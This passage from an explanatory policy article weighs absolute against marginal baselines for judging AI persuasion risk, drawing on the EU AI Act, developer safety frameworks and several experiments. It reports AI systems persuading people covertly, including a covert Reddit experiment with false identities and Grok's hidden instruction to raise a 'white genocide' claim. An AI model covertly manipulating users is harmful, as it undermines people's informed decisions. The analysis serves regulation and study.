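- The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they "would not have otherwise" decided.
- The result is significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

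The baseline in the third condition is what the person would have decided without the manipulation, so a company can't defend a deceptive chatbot by showing that a deceptive leaflet would have worked just as well. The ban also doesn't depend on tailoring. An accurate message about step-free boarding uses no banned technique, however much personal data went into it, but a chatbot spreading the ambulance story could break the law if it did significant harm.

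Lawmakers extended Article 5 in 2026 but left the manipulation ban in place. According to Digital Policy Alert, the additions that took effect on 2 December concern apps that create fake nude images and AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

### The case for a baseline

Without a baseline, assessors can easily blame AI for harms that people already cause by other means. For example, restricting language models would not have stopped the boycott ads of 2016, but restricting how advertisers choose their audience might have. An old harm is as bad as a new one, as supporters of absolute standards could point out, but that is a reason to act against the harm whatever tool people use, rather than to single out AI.

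Comparing AI with existing technology also helps focus effort on what has changed. AI has made personal conversations with voters far cheaper, but giving a chatbot information about a voter in advance makes those conversations only slightly more persuasive. A regulator who saw only the chatbot's total effect might restrict the use of personal data and overlook the cheap conversations.

Using existing technology as the baseline works only for changes that someone has thought to measure. Kapoor and colleagues concede that their framework does not cover "unknown unknowns". An assistant that someone has confided in every day for ten years has no obvious baseline, and a short experiment with strangers is a poor substitute.

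Finally, asking for a baseline exposes weak evidence. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of language models that can accurately describe dangerous pathogens. Much of the same information is available on the internet, so this ability alone doesn't show that the models add risk. Similarly, showing that a model's message persuades people more than no message doesn't establish added risk, because a competent human writer's message would do the same.

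But weak evidence of a marginal risk does not show that the risk is low, especially where ethical limits rule out the most informative experiments. Linch gives an example of how much the setting can matter. When contractors rated GPT-4o's written arguments for OpenAI, the model scored at about the 78th percentile of human writers. In the covert Reddit experiment, its replies reached about the 98th percentile. The two tests differed in many ways, including the use of false identities on Reddit. If regulators wait for proof of marginal harm, the public bears the risk in the meantime. The EU code therefore includes the precautionary principle for cases where scientific data is missing or poor.

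### The case against

*The baseline may itself be harmful.* Suppose targeted ads trick 500 people in the tram town into bad loans every year, and AI-tailored ads would trick 510. The marginal risk is ten people, which leaves out the harm already done to the first 500. Kapoor and colleagues partly address this by allowing hypothetical baselines. If honest targeted ads would lead only 50 people into bad loans, the marginal risk of AI-tailored ads against that baseline is 460 people. Choosing between the two baselines is partly a moral judgement about what lenders should be allowed to do, so analysts should explain their choice.

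Risk can grow in small steps. If each new model is 5% more persuasive than the last, and its developer treats 5% as negligible, the tenth new model will be 63% more persuasive than the original. The EU code has a version of this problem because it lets developers disregard "minor increases" in ability when they compare a model with a reference model. But the reference model must usually have gone through the full assessment, which makes it harder to chain exemptions together. Models released before the code was published can also serve as references, unless there are reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable.

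A fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, solves this problem but becomes harder to use over time. Researchers can still show people an ad from 2021, but they will struggle to find a control group that has never used a chatbot. People may also have become warier of persuasion, or more used to trusting machines.

*Once one company has released a dangerous model, the next can argue that its own adds little risk.* OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model with weaker ones, provided that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces it, and its safeguards remain stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind doesn't attach such conditions to its own rule about other public models. OpenAI's conditions cover only the risks it formally tracks, which don't include manipulation.

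A small average effect can conceal a large increase in rare, severe harm. Suppose one in 1,000 people who receive an ordinary scam message lose their savings, and an AI-tailored message raises this to three in 1,000. The number of victims would triple, but average trust in the message might barely change. Supporters of a baseline can reply that researchers could measure marginal risk by comparing how many people suffer a serious loss with and without AI. To reliably detect the increase in this example, they would need roughly 8,000 people in each group, and they would have to simulate the scam without taking anyone's savings.

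*Total harm still matters.* Suppose scammers used to message a million people and trick 100 of them. With AI, they message two million and trick 220. Each message is only 10% more effective, but the number of victims has risen by 120%. The effect per message is therefore a poor measure of risk, but a correct estimate of marginal risk would include the extra messages. The objection has more force when existing harm is close to what a society can tolerate. A small addition may then be too much, and recognizing this requires measuring the total.

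Kapoor and colleagues also point out that their framework provides no way to weigh the risks of releasing a model against the benefits. A low marginal risk is therefore not enough reason to release a model, and the benefits can sometimes outweigh a high one.

*Some harm may be irreversible.* Mowshowitz worries that people might be unable to stop mass persuasion once it began, because they would already have been persuaded not to. If so, it would be too late to act by the time researchers could measure the marginal harm. In existing experiments, most of the effect of a conversation fades within months, which is somewhat reassuring. But a temporary change of opinion can still decide an election, and the winner stays in office after the effect has faded.

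### One experiment, two verdicts

Suppose a regulator decides to act whenever AI moves opinions by three points or more. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, GPT-4's tailored messages moved people 4.83 points compared with no message, but 1.4 points less than its generic messages did. The regulator would have to act if the baseline were no message, but could ignore tailoring if the baseline were a generic message.

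Both verdicts are reasonable, but they concern different questions. GPT-4 can write persuasive messages, which is relevant to what safeguards it needs. Knowing the readers' demographic traits did not make its messages measurably more persuasive, so the experiment provides no reason to restrict such data on grounds of persuasion. It would be a mistake to cite the 4.83 points as the power of microtargeting, or the lack of a measurable gain from targeting as proof that AI persuasion is harmless.

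### Which baseline suits which decision

| Decision | Useful baseline | What the comparison leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to release a model | Tools from before generative AI, and models already available to the public | Harm that people already cause with those tools |
| Whether to restrict personal data | The same AI system without the data | The loss of privacy, which matters even if nobody changes their mind |
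| How to regulate political ads | A conventionally targeted campaign with the same budget | Deception that is just as common in both campaigns |
| Which safeguards to require | The same AI system without the safeguard | Whether the remaining harm is acceptable |

*Releasing a model* calls for two baselines. A comparison with the tools of 2021 shows how far the total risk has risen, while one with the models already available shows how much harm the developer could prevent by holding back its own. Reach matters in both comparisons. A competitor's model that few people use is a poor baseline for one that the developer will put into an app with a billion users.

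Developers also have to decide how to release a model. If they let anyone download it, they can't take it back or monitor how people use it. The relevant baseline for that choice is the same model offered through the company's own service. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming the service would be safe, since its safeguards can fail too.

Restricting personal data affects both targeting and tailoring, so regulators need a separate comparison for each. The 0.43-point gain measures only how much more persuasive personal data makes a conversation, not the harm a casino could do by using that data to find problem gamblers.

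Regulating political ads is harder because nobody has run a trial comparing tailoring by language models with existing ad targeting. Regulators can ban deception without that trial, because a rule against lying to voters about how to vote doesn't depend on which technology spreads the lie. They need the trial mainly for rules that treat AI differently from other campaign tools, such as a ban on AI-written ads.

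Setting safeguards requires comparing versions of the same system. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. To measure the effect of a hidden instruction like this, researchers should compare the chatbot with and without it. Velez and colleagues did so in their own experiment, so that experiment is a better guide to rules about hidden persuasion than a comparison with television ads would be.

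The comparison shows how much a safeguard helps, but an absolute limit is still necessary. If a warning cuts the number of people a chatbot tricks from 1,000 to 500, the warning works well, but the chatbot may still be too dangerous to keep online.

### Reporting both figures, with reach

Developers and researchers could avoid much of the confusion by publishing absolute and marginal figures together. For a chatbot, they could report how many people it would reach and how many it is likely to harm, the same figures for existing tools, and how often the chatbot causes severe harm.

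The experiment by Velez and colleagues shows why a risk assessment should include reach, since their covert assistant had few chances to raise its subject. They estimate that without the economic news story and suggested topics, reaching the same share of people would have taken 11 more weeks. They conclude that to have much effect, a company would have to persuade people openly, which would be easier to regulate and more likely to annoy customers.

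Outside researchers rarely know how many people have a given kind of conversation with a commercial chatbot, so they depend on its developer for that figure. Under the European Commission's code, wide reach can make a risk more serious, and the number of users is listed among the sources of risk. However, developers send their full risk reports to the EU's AI Office and only have to publish summaries "as necessary".
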